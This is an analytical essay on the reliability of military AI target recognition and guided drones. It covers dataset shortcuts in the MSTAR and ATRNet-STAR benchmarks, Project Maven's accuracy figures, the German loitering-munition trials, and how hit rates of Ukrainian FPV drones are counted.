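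Some of the civilians died because they were near a real ISIS target, but many others died because the coalition had the wrong target. *The Uncounted* opens with the story of Basim Razzo, who was at home in Mosul on the night of 20 September 2015 when an air strike destroyed the house and killed his wife and other members of his family. The coalition had mistaken the house for a car-bomb factory, and it published video of the strike as a success. As with the Chinese embassy, the bombs hit what the crew aimed at, so better guidance would not have prevented the strike.

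Khan then obtained more than 1,300 of the military's own reports on alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. The reports recorded what the attackers had believed, so Khan could compare those beliefs with accounts from people on the ground. Khan traced the deaths mostly to flawed intelligence, misidentified targets and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. For example, an analyst who expects fighters in a house may assume that any man who enters it is a fighter.

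Reporters could also use the files to test how the military judged complaints. The New York Times, which published the results in 2021, found that officials had dismissed many allegations after hardly any evaluation. Its reporters visited the sites of a sample of dismissed cases and of some the military had accepted as credible. They needed the dismissed cases to estimate how many real deaths the military had rejected, since the credible ones could only show whether it had the details right. Democracy Now! (2021) reports that they visited dozens of sites and interviewed scores of survivors.

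The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in the campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. On their visits, which also covered Afghanistan, reporters found hundreds of deaths the military had not counted, though the newspaper says nobody can establish the full toll. The reporters chose their cases from files of allegations, so this later work, unlike the survey of 103 sites, cannot give a rate of deaths per strike. In Iraq and Syria, it also leaves out strikes that nobody had reported to the military. People monitoring casualties from AI-assisted strikes face the same gap.

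## Laboratory tests of target recognition software

Unlike investigators in Kosovo and Iraq, who had to work out afterwards what the bombs had hit, laboratory testers know what every picture shows, because somebody parked the vehicles and recorded which was which. They can therefore count exactly how often a recognition program is right. But the program may be right for reasons unrelated to the vehicles, in which case its score is a poor guide to how it will do on other pictures.

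### The network that learned the weather

Lecturers often explain this danger with a story about the US Army. In a common version, researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to find tanks hidden among trees. They took 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 of woods without. They trained the network on half of each set until its answers were right, and kept the other half for a test. The network got every test photograph right, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

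The story of a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned some other difference between the photographs is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to the early 1990s, describes a search of more than five years that found no original source. The versions also contradict each other. In some, the photographs of tanks were sunny and those of empty woods were cloudy. In others, the difference was the time of day or how the film was developed. One person who heard the story in 1984 remembered pigeons instead of a network.

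The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark at a conference. In 2013 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles some 50 years earlier about a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had pointed out that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. There is no sign that anybody checked. At about the time of the talk, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford were building a program to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. Their early studies used a processing step that removes overall brightness, so if this was the program Fredkin heard about, the weather probably did not help it recognise tanks.

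The kind of mistake in the story does happen, though. The essay mentions an image program that recognised horses by the copyright watermark on their photographs. Such a mistake can also survive a test in the way the story describes. In the story, the researchers' test photographs came from the same days as the training photographs, so they contained the same accidental clue.

Developers of target recognition software generally divide labelled pictures into a training set and a test set, and usually score the program by its overall accuracy on the test set. If they divide the pictures at random, many in the test set will be nearly identical to ones in the training set. A more realistic split keeps all the pictures from one place, sensor or viewing angle out of the training set and uses them for the test.

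### MSTAR

The best-known collection for military targets is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. It consists of synthetic aperture radar images, which a computer builds from the echoes that a radar collects as it flies past, by day or night and in any weather. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross report in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* that the public images came from one type of radar at two sites, near Huntsville in Alabama in 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 1996. Most studies use ten vehicles: a truck, a bulldozer and eight Soviet-designed combat vehicles such as the T-72 tank.

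*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes the standard test. The software learns from 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and testers score it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Wise and colleagues' counts for the same 14 individual vehicles at the two angles add up to exactly these totals, so the test shows the software vehicles it has already seen, from a viewpoint two degrees closer to the horizon. Modern networks score about 99 per cent.

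The MSTAR programme's planners knew that this test was easy. Keydel, Lee and Moore warned in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that software which compares new images with measured ones can only handle situations that the measured images cover. The collection therefore includes some harder cases, such as steeper views, T-72s with extra fuel barrels or added armour, and vehicles with their turrets turned.

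*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 50 ways in which researchers have arranged MSTAR into tests, and reports that many algorithms have reached peak performance even on changes of angle and vehicle version. More than half of all studies of target recognition in radar images still use MSTAR. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) also treats it as the standard benchmark but points out its weaknesses.

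Anyone can download the test images with their labels, so researchers can keep trying methods until one scores well. After 25 years of public access, the benchmark has little independence left as a test. Ross and Mossing (1999) wrote that MSTAR's own evaluations had taught the programme which aspects of independence are critical in a test.

### Recognising a vehicle from the ground around it

Another weakness is that programs can identify vehicles from the background, which was the same in MSTAR's training and test images. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several programs scored well this way. Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network. Each image is 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested the network on the frames alone. It identified the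 missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The reason is unclear, because the details of how the Air Force collected the images are not public.

A network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings still scored 98.5 per cent, so the ground does not account for 73 of the 99 points in a normal score. Shaya's experiment measures how much information the background contains, while other experiments measure how much an ordinary network relies on it. Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarises, trained a network on whole images, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent when they removed the ground from the test images. Some of that fall may have come from the blank areas, which the network had not seen in training. Geng and colleagues replaced the ground with different ground instead of removing it, and accuracy still fell to between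 50 and 60 per cent.

### New angles and new places

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. Shaya points out that their total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The dataset still has 97,375 separate images, several times as many as MSTAR.

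Liu and colleagues tested ten recognition methods on several splits of the collection. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt, a widely used image-recognition network, and for the best method on each split. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

| How the test images differ from the training images | ConvNeXt | Best of ten methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, no deliberate difference | 96.0% | 96.4% |
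| Different radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Steeper view: trained at 15 degrees, tested at 30 to 60 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Different side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% |

The random split had over three times as many training images as the split by place, which could explain some of the fall. Another of their tests suggests that this difference explains little. ConvNeXt scored 81.6 per cent on test images from similar conditions after training on only 18,071 images of 50 vehicle types, slightly fewer images than in the split by place.

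Shaya used the same collection to measure how much of the loss in new places came from the background. A ConvNeXt network scored 97 per cent on fresh images from the places where it had trained and 23 per cent in new places. When Shaya blanked out everything beyond a square around the vehicle, the score in new places rose to 31 per cent. This recovered only eight of the 74 lost points.

Leftover background probably explains part of the rest. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, so about two-thirds of the network's input was still ground. The vehicles also look different in cluttered places. Liu and colleagues note that buildings can cast radar shadows over vehicles, and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap with the vehicles' own.

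Changes of angle similarly reduced accuracy. Shaya trained networks on the same number of images each time, but from different angles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. On average, the networks scored 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

Armies will rarely have pictures of every vehicle from every angle. Shaya simulated this gap by training a network on images of all 40 vehicle types from 15 degrees, but of only 30 from 60 degrees. When tested at 60 degrees, the network recognised 69 per cent of the images of those 30 types, so a user might think it worked fairly well at that angle. But it recognised 9 per cent of the images of the other ten types. Networks trained without any images from 60 degrees did better, at 22 per cent.

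The network labelled nearly 90 per cent of the images of the ten missing types as one of the 30 it had been trained on from that angle. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only the labels, not the network's confidence, and the network could not answer "unknown". If a targeting system's library is full of army vehicles but lacks a local civilian truck, the system could label that truck as an army vehicle. Because the angle of an image is always known, Shaya suggests that the system send the image to an analyst whenever its library has no similar view of a candidate vehicle.

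### A positioning system in two mines

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured the effect of a random split on a system unrelated to weapons. It estimates a person's position in a mine, where satellite navigation does not work, from small distortions that the rock causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Two people walked through an old silver mine in Germany carrying smartphones that recorded the field. The researchers trained networks to identify the stretch of tunnel and the walking direction, with 95 possible answers. They scored each network by its precision, averaged over the possible answers.

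They trained 112 network designs, each under three different splits:

| Source of the test recordings | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random split of the same walks | 0.99 |
| A phone that supplied no training data | 0.80 |
| A person and a phone that supplied no training data | 0.53 |

The random split overstated a design's precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. Overlapping recordings caused much of this. The networks worked on windows of up to 14 seconds, and each window could start a fiftieth of a second after the last, so neighbouring windows shared up to 99.86 per cent of their data. A random split therefore put nearly identical windows in the training and test sets. Radar images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are also nearly identical, as are consecutive frames of drone video.

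The random split was also a bad way to choose between designs. Among the 83 that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse when tested with a new phone or a new person, so a buyer who picked the highest score would probably have got one of the weaker ones.

The researchers returned to the silver mine 34 months after the first recordings, with a phone released since then and a person whose recordings they had kept out of the training data. Part of the route was closed, so only 42 of the 95 answers were still possible. Networks using the most reliable kind of input had a median precision of 0.42, compared with 0.02 for guessing. The same networks had scored 0.66 on that person's original recordings.

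The 0.24 drop in the later test is separate from the 0.41 difference between two ways of testing on the original recordings. The passage of time does not account for the whole drop, because someone had removed the markers along the route and the researchers had to put them back using plans and landmarks. When they counted a neighbouring stretch as correct, precision rose to 0.64. The second mine, a former uranium mine, had no later test, but its best networks also fell from nearly 1.00 on the random split to 0.61 with a new person.

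### Whether more data solves the problem

A common reply, made in the essay on the tank story, is that such failures come from small, uniform collections of photographs and that large, varied ones prevent them. A trick such as measuring brightness can separate two sets of photographs, but it is unlikely to work for a thousand kinds of object photographed by many people with many cameras, so a network trained on such a collection has to learn shapes. The essay also cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros, in which a car recognition program's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent on a different collection of photographs. The loss was large, but the program still worked to some extent.

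Liu and colleagues' results allow a more direct check. They tested a network design, HiViT, and SARATR-X, which has the same design but was first trained on about 180,000 radar images.

| Test | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| New frequency band | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| New polarisation | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Steeper view | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| Different side of the vehicle | 22.8% | 26.4% |
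| New kind of place | 15.8% | 19.5% |

The extra images raised every score. They also cut the drop in score on a new frequency band from 16 points to seven, and on a new polarisation from 20 to 12. But the drops with a new angle or a new place stayed the same or grew slightly. Shaya found that SARATR-X was also four to six points better than ConvNeXt at naming vehicles from the background alone, so training on more radar images had not stopped it from using the background.

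More training data helps greatly if it covers the conditions of use. ConvNeXt scored 96 per cent when its training images came from every place and angle in the collection, although background clues and near-duplicate images probably inflated that score. When the total number of images is fixed, replacing some with images from the wrong conditions can lower accuracy. Shaya's networks scored 71 per cent on views from 45 degrees after training only on views from 30 degrees, but 64 per cent when half of the training images came from 15 degrees instead. An army would therefore need images of the right vehicles, from roughly the right angles, in the kind of terrain where it will fight, and it may not know where that is until the war starts.

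A military could also keep training the software during a war. In 2003, Wise and colleagues built a set of test "missions" for this. The software starts with 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 of empty ground. After it judges each new image, it receives the correct answer and can adjust. They assumed that human analysts would supply these answers without mistakes, but acknowledged that real analysts would make some. In a war, the answers would often come from the same kind of after-strike judgement that was unreliable in Laos and Kosovo.

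### What a collection of pictures leaves out

Most of these tests cover only one step of the software's work. Wise and colleagues explain that a full radar image may cover a square kilometre or more. One program searches it for anything that might be a target and cuts out small images, which another program then classifies. The usual MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR tests start from cut-outs that each contain a vehicle, so their scores include no false alarms from empty ground. When Wise and colleagues ran a search program over 100 MSTAR images of background, it picked out 1,160 target-like objects, including small buildings, trees, rocks and bits of fence. Software that must assign each cut-out to one of ten vehicle types would label all of these objects as vehicles.

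Testers can add such pictures to a collection, along with new places and angles, but not conditions that nobody has foreseen. Developers often rely on what Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that the pictures in training, testing and use are all of the same kind. Safety engineers usually write down the conditions a system is meant for and treat its test results as valid only within them. That works for a factory robot but less well for a targeting system, because the enemy chooses many of the conditions.

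Tests also leave out some of the hardest cases because researchers must be certain of each label. Liu and colleagues parked the vehicles a set distance apart and flew mostly at night, in light winds and without rain. They marked each vehicle's position using ordinary photographs and a record of where they had parked it. The test left out vehicles that trees or buildings hid too well to label.

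## Military trials of recognition software and AI-guided drones

Military trials can test conditions that a collection of labelled pictures leaves out, such as a different sensor, bad weather, soldiers at the controls and live warheads. In these trials, recognition software has scored below 30 per cent and attack drones have had hit rates above 90 per cent. Most covered only a few conditions, and armies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which ones.

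### One missile, then several

The experimental program that Simpson described in 2021 worked well under perfect conditions, with data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about a quarter of the time.

The switch changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so the test cannot show which change reduced accuracy. The new angle could have caused most of the drop, since Shaya's radar networks also lost most of their accuracy when the view changed by 45 degrees.

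The program's confidence scores worried Simpson more than its errors. An operator who used the scores to decide which answers to check would probably have missed most of the mistakes.

Simpson blamed the training data, and *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains why better data are hard to get. A military may hold a great deal of overhead footage but very little from other viewpoints, because nobody needed those views on the battlefield. The Air Force cannot film Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, the way makers of driverless cars can film pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones.

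The figure of "maybe about 25 per cent" is rough and covers one program and one kind of target, so it is a poor guide to how other software would score. It did not come from the field, although Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions".

### Project Maven's recognition scores

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, started with a demonstration. For $120,000, a startup trained a model on unclassified drone videos to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The article reviews *Project Maven*, a 2026 history by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

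Maven's models were meant to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, because the military was recording far more footage than its analysts could watch. The project later added photographs, security camera footage and, from 2020, satellite images. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a separate platform that displays the models' detections.

More than half of the early detections were wrong, and the team found it hard to measure progress. Manson told The Wire China that the team had no baseline for how well people did the same job. The labels were also inconsistent. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. Testers compare the software's answers with the labels, so bad labels make the test results less reliable as well as harming the training.

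In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data that put Maven at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. The table gives other figures for Maven's models.

| Who or what identified the objects | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Human analysts (published 2024) | 84% |
| Maven overall (published 2024) | about 60% |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility (published 2024) | below 30% |
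| Maven's models in Afghanistan | 70% |
| Maven's models in the Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Maven's models in Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% |

The Afghan figure comes from *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, and the figures for the Philippines and Ukraine come from Manson's interview. In the Philippines, people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models seem to have relied on the background, as the networks in the radar laboratory did.

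The 60 per cent is an average over the conditions the testers chose. Air Force Times does not report how many pictures they used or how many false alarms there were. It is also unclear whether the figure is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right.

The difference matters for how an army combines software and people. Suppose the figures are shares of real targets found, and that software and analysts miss targets independently. If the analysts search every picture themselves and also look at whatever Maven flags, together they could find up to 94 per cent of the targets. If the analysts look only at what Maven flags, they can find at most 60 per cent.

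Manson's sources preferred to have software search and people check the results, because software can cover more territory than any human could. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software that finds 60 per cent of the targets in all the images could therefore be far more useful than analysts who find 84 per cent in a tiny sample, provided that false alarms don't take up all the time saved.

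Early in the war in Ukraine, the models could not recognise Russian tanks or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for battle damage assessment. The Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. Scores then began to rise again. According to Kraus, by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine possible targets that it had found with Maven's help. Manson warns that a country relying on AI in the opening days of a war will not have months to retrain its models.

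The 2024 figures are now old, and the newer evidence includes no percentages. In 2023 the project began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy on ships is still below what anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking. The 2026 CSIS account, which draws on Manson's book, official demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, gives no newer recognition score.

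### Scarlet Dragon and the value of speed

The 18th Airborne Corps, whose analysts scored 84 per cent, developed Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers and software developers practising the whole process together, from searching for targets to firing at them. They started with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to regular exercises, so they soon found out what had failed.

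In the first exercise, in late 2020, the software found an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, and a Marine missile unit hit it. Passing the target's details to the Marines took more than 12 hours (743 minutes). By August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute, its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said in a talk reported by C4ISRNET.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the target in a 2020 exercise as a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the target before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. If the tank was inflatable, the software still did what the exercise required, but selecting an inflatable tank in Kosovo would have wasted a bomb on a decoy.

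The times of 743 minutes and one minute measure how fast a target's details were passed on, not whether the target was correctly identified. The other well-known result, that about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, measures staffing. Probasco's team based its study on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. The study left out the details of the system because the military was still using it. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting.

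In the study's one observation about accuracy, soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Soldiers and developers can fix such problems quickly when they work side by side. Testers and evaluators also took part in the exercises, but the study is about how the system was built rather than how often it was wrong.

Speed can help accuracy. A missile launcher that moves every hour will be gone after 12 hours, and a team that saves time on paperwork could spend it on checking. The corps's leaders, however, want to use the time to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to leave a target alone. With 20 people, that is one decision per person every 72 seconds, even if nobody checks a colleague's work. If one decision in 50 is wrong, a team makes two mistakes an hour at 100 decisions an hour and 20 at 1,000.

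### Attack drones on the range

A loitering munition is a drone that can circle over an area while its operator looks for a target, then dive into the target and explode. Newer models carry terminal guidance software that lets them follow a target after jamming cuts the radio link. Germany wanted several thousand for the armoured brigade it is stationing in Lithuania, and in 2025 its army and the British Army tested drones from two German startups, Helsing and Stark.

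Stark's drone, the Virtus, has a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top diving speed of 250 kilometres an hour, according to the company. In October 2025 it attempted two strikes at Haraka Storm, a British exercise in Kenya, and two in a German trial near Munster, and missed all four times. The Jerusalem Post, retelling an investigation by the Financial Times, adds that one drone in Germany veered off course, caught fire and fell into a wood. Helsing's HX-2 hit with all 17 launches near Munster, according to UNITED24 Media, and Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* credits it with five hits in Kenya. (The Jerusalem Post has the two Helsing counts the other way round.)

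The results were leaked, and the German military declined to comment at the time. Two months later it held more tests at the Altmark training area, and General Carsten Breuer, its highest-ranking officer, announced a hit rate above 90 per cent. DroneXL (2026) reports that Breuer's figure covered both the HX-2 and the Virtus. In 2026 the US Army tested the HX-2 at Pabradė in Lithuania and recorded 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*.

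The last column of the table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true hit rate, calculated from each count assuming the shots were independent.

| Trial | Drone | Hits | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, October 2025 | Virtus | 0 of 2 | 78% or lower |
| Munster, October 2025 | Virtus | 0 of 2 | 78% or lower |
| Munster, October 2025 | HX-2 | 17 of 17 | 84% or higher |
| Altmark, December 2025 | both | "above 90%" | depends on the number of shots |
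| Pabradė, 2026 | HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 67% or higher |

Together, the four misses put the Virtus's hit rate at 53 per cent or lower, which is a wide range. A drone that hit half the time would miss four times in a row about once in 16 tries, but one that hit nine times in ten would do so only once in 10,000. So unless one fault, such as a bad batch of parts, affected all four drones, either the Virtus improved a great deal between October and December or the December test was much easier.

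Both may be true. Stark had two months to work on the drone. The December target was the size of a truck. SPARTANAT (2026) describes the next series, at Ohrdruf in April 2026, as more complex, with both moving and stationary targets. DroneXL does not report how many shots the 90 per cent figure is based on. Ten hits out of 11 would be enough to claim it, and a drone with a true hit rate of only 64 per cent could produce that result.

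Stark did not deny the misses. It said it had crashed a hundred times and that this was how it tested and developed its drones. A spokesperson told Militarnyi (*Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*) that both trials were experimental and that the company was still adapting the Virtus for Britain and Germany. The version used in Ukraine works differently, with one drone finding the target and another striking it. The spokesperson also said Stark had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. This is consistent with missing both targets, because a mission can succeed without any attempt to hit something.

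Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the Kenyan exercise, and even Stark's competitors defended the company. One source pointed out that a large, established arms company might have had the same problems, but could have found and fixed them privately at its own test centre. This is a fair defence, and also a reason to distrust comparisons based on the failures that became public. It is a weaker defence of what Stark had told its customers. That autumn its chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, said on German television that feedback placed the Virtus "among the absolute top performers".

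The Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, said every manufacturer in the December tests scored direct hits. But Rheinmetall, an arms company competing for the same contracts, had failed to present a working demonstrator, according to sources cited by DroneXL.

### Buying before the tests were over

Parliament's budget committee approved the purchase in February 2026 and cut its long-term ceiling from €4.3 billion to €2 billion. Neither drone had yet passed its trials with live warheads. Both did so in November, mostly at a weapons range in Meppen. The drones had to hit their assigned targets reliably and the warheads had to go off properly, according to the military's announcement, reproduced in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). The announcement gives no hit rate. Full qualification was still under way, but Höller's *German attack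 drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the procurement office expected the first deliveries before the end of the year.

The Bundeswehr deliberately let development, testing and qualification overlap in its contracts so that troops get the drones sooner, and it included criteria for cancelling. This approach is reasonable if the army is willing to cancel and does not plan its operations around the figures from the early trials.

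*Loitering Munition* (hartpunkt, 2026) reports that the Bundeswehr apparently expects a hit rate of at least 25 per cent in combat. At 25 per cent, a brigade would need about eight drones for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target, whereas one would be enough at a hit rate of 90 per cent. American planners in 1942 also allowed for their bombers being less accurate in combat, but the results were still worse than they had assumed.

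### What the trials leave out

The Bundeswehr held its trials on ranges with no enemy present. A crew on a range knows that there is a target and is likely to see only that target or empty ground. A high hit rate there is therefore weak evidence that a drone would avoid a farmer's lorry or find a tank under a net. In April 2026 Stark described its systems as performing reliably in battlefield conditions, but these trials took place on a training area.

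The American trial at Pabradė was more demanding because the HX-2 had to find and track its targets under jamming, though the organisers decided how strong the jamming would be. Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the brigade in Lithuania used loitering munitions for the first time in an exercise with two opposing sides. An opponent who hides and moves makes targets harder to find, but nobody can fire a live warhead at soldiers playing the enemy, so such an exercise is a better test of finding targets than of hitting them.

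Trials are also short, and their participants are rested. Resilience Media reports that crews in Kenya worked in 35-degree heat, torrential rain and flying termites, and that soldiers were supposed to test the equipment themselves. But two people told the Financial Times that Stark would not let soldiers fly its drones. The Bundeswehr has since involved future users early in its own testing, which should help, but practice can't reproduce weeks of danger and lost sleep. American aircrews fired the Sparrow missile correctly in 96 per cent of practice shots but in 68 per cent of shots over Vietnam.

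Most of the German trials took place in Germany, but the brigade would fight in Lithuania, perhaps in snow. Maven's scores were lower in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. That is a good reason to repeat the tests in Lithuania in winter for drones that recognise their targets with a camera.

The trials with published counts were small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone hits at least nine times in ten under one set of conditions, testers need 29 hits in a row or 45 hits in 46 shots. Testing separately in open country, woodland, snow and jamming and against moving targets would take at least 145 shots. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) gives the planned purchase as up to 12,000 drones for up to €900 million, or about €75,000 each. At that price, 145 drones would cost about €11 million, less than 4 per cent of one company's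 €300 million share.

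## AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both use drones with terminal guidance, under jamming that is not controlled as it would be in a trial. The best-known figure from the war, which comes from interviews, is that guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The few published counts of real flights show lower hit rates, and each covers a different set of flights.

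### How the guidance works

Much of the fighting involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft with four propellers and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and steers the drone into the target by radio. The radio link often fails near the target. Portable Russian jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal as the drone descends. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes pilots who make the drone climb, point it at the target and hope that inertia carries it there.

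With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the video, then flips a switch to have software mark the target, track it and steer the drone into it. If the pilot locks on from outside a jammer's range, the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot.

People still find most targets and approve the strikes. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reports that Ukraine requires a human to make any decision to strike. Some newer drones can pick out a target themselves and wait for the pilot to confirm it. Once a drone loses its link to the pilot, though, the pilot can no longer correct a mistake.

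### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several, from different military organisations and companies, agreed that the figures were correct. CSIS does not report who counted the hits, how many flights there were, or whether the total included drones that failed to take off or never found a target. The interviewees may all have heard the same estimate, and some sell guidance systems.

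The definition of a hit is also loose. Operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, meaning it will probably strike a tank but not necessarily at a weak point.

The 70 to 80 per cent success rate for drones with terminal guidance may not cover the same flights as the rates for ordinary FPV drones. Front-line operators told CSIS that ordinary FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Those rates are for whole missions, but terminal guidance starts only when the drone is within sight of a target that the operator has confirmed. If the 70 to 80 per cent rate is measured from that point, it excludes every drone lost on the way.

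CSIS also concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is correct if the success rate rises from 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent, but a rise from 10 per cent would be seven- or eightfold. Breaking Defense (2025) used the three-to-fourfold estimate and projected that giving half of Ukraine's new drones AI guidance would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half the drones hit four times as often and the rest hit as often as before, the number of hits rises two and a half times. To reach a twelvefold increase, Ukraine would also need nearly five times as many drones.

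Makers' claims about recognition are even harder to check. According to CSIS, software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can identify eight kinds of target (infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks) and lock on from a kilometre away with a precision of roughly 90 centimetres. None of these figures measures how often the software misses a target or raises a false alarm.

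### One team's flights, counted five ways

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. The team flew ordinary radio-controlled drones. Jajcay counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached and hit the intended, correctly identified target and the charge exploded. By that standard, 43 per cent of sorties succeeded.

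Out of every 100 sorties, enemy jamming brought down 31 drones, Ukrainian jamming about three, and interference from other drones at least three more. About ten drones hit the target but their charge did not explode. A quarter of all drones had a fault that stopped them taking off, so 100 sorties used up roughly 133 drones. The team also declined some requests because of weather, faults or jamming, and counting these lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

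| What the successes are divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All missions requested, including declined ones | 43 of about 143 to 215 | 20–30% |
| All drones prepared for launch | 43 of 133 | 32% |
| All sorties flown | 43 of 100 | 43% |
| Sorties not lost to jamming or interference | 43 of 63 | 68% |
| The same, with unexploded hits counted as successes | 53 of 63 | 84% |

A team without AI guidance could therefore truthfully quote a rate of 68 or 84 per cent, about the same as the figures for AI-guided drones.

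Jajcay's numbers also suggest that guidance could have raised the team's success rate per sortie from 43 to 68 per cent, if it had saved all 37 drones lost to jamming and interference and these had then done as well as the others. Reaching 80 per cent would have been very difficult, because 10 of the 53 drones that reached the target did not explode. With the same charges, the success rate would have been 81 per cent even if every drone had arrived.

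These numbers come from one team, and most of its sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, which may have been easier targets. A team with different pilots or drones, or facing different jammers, would get different numbers.

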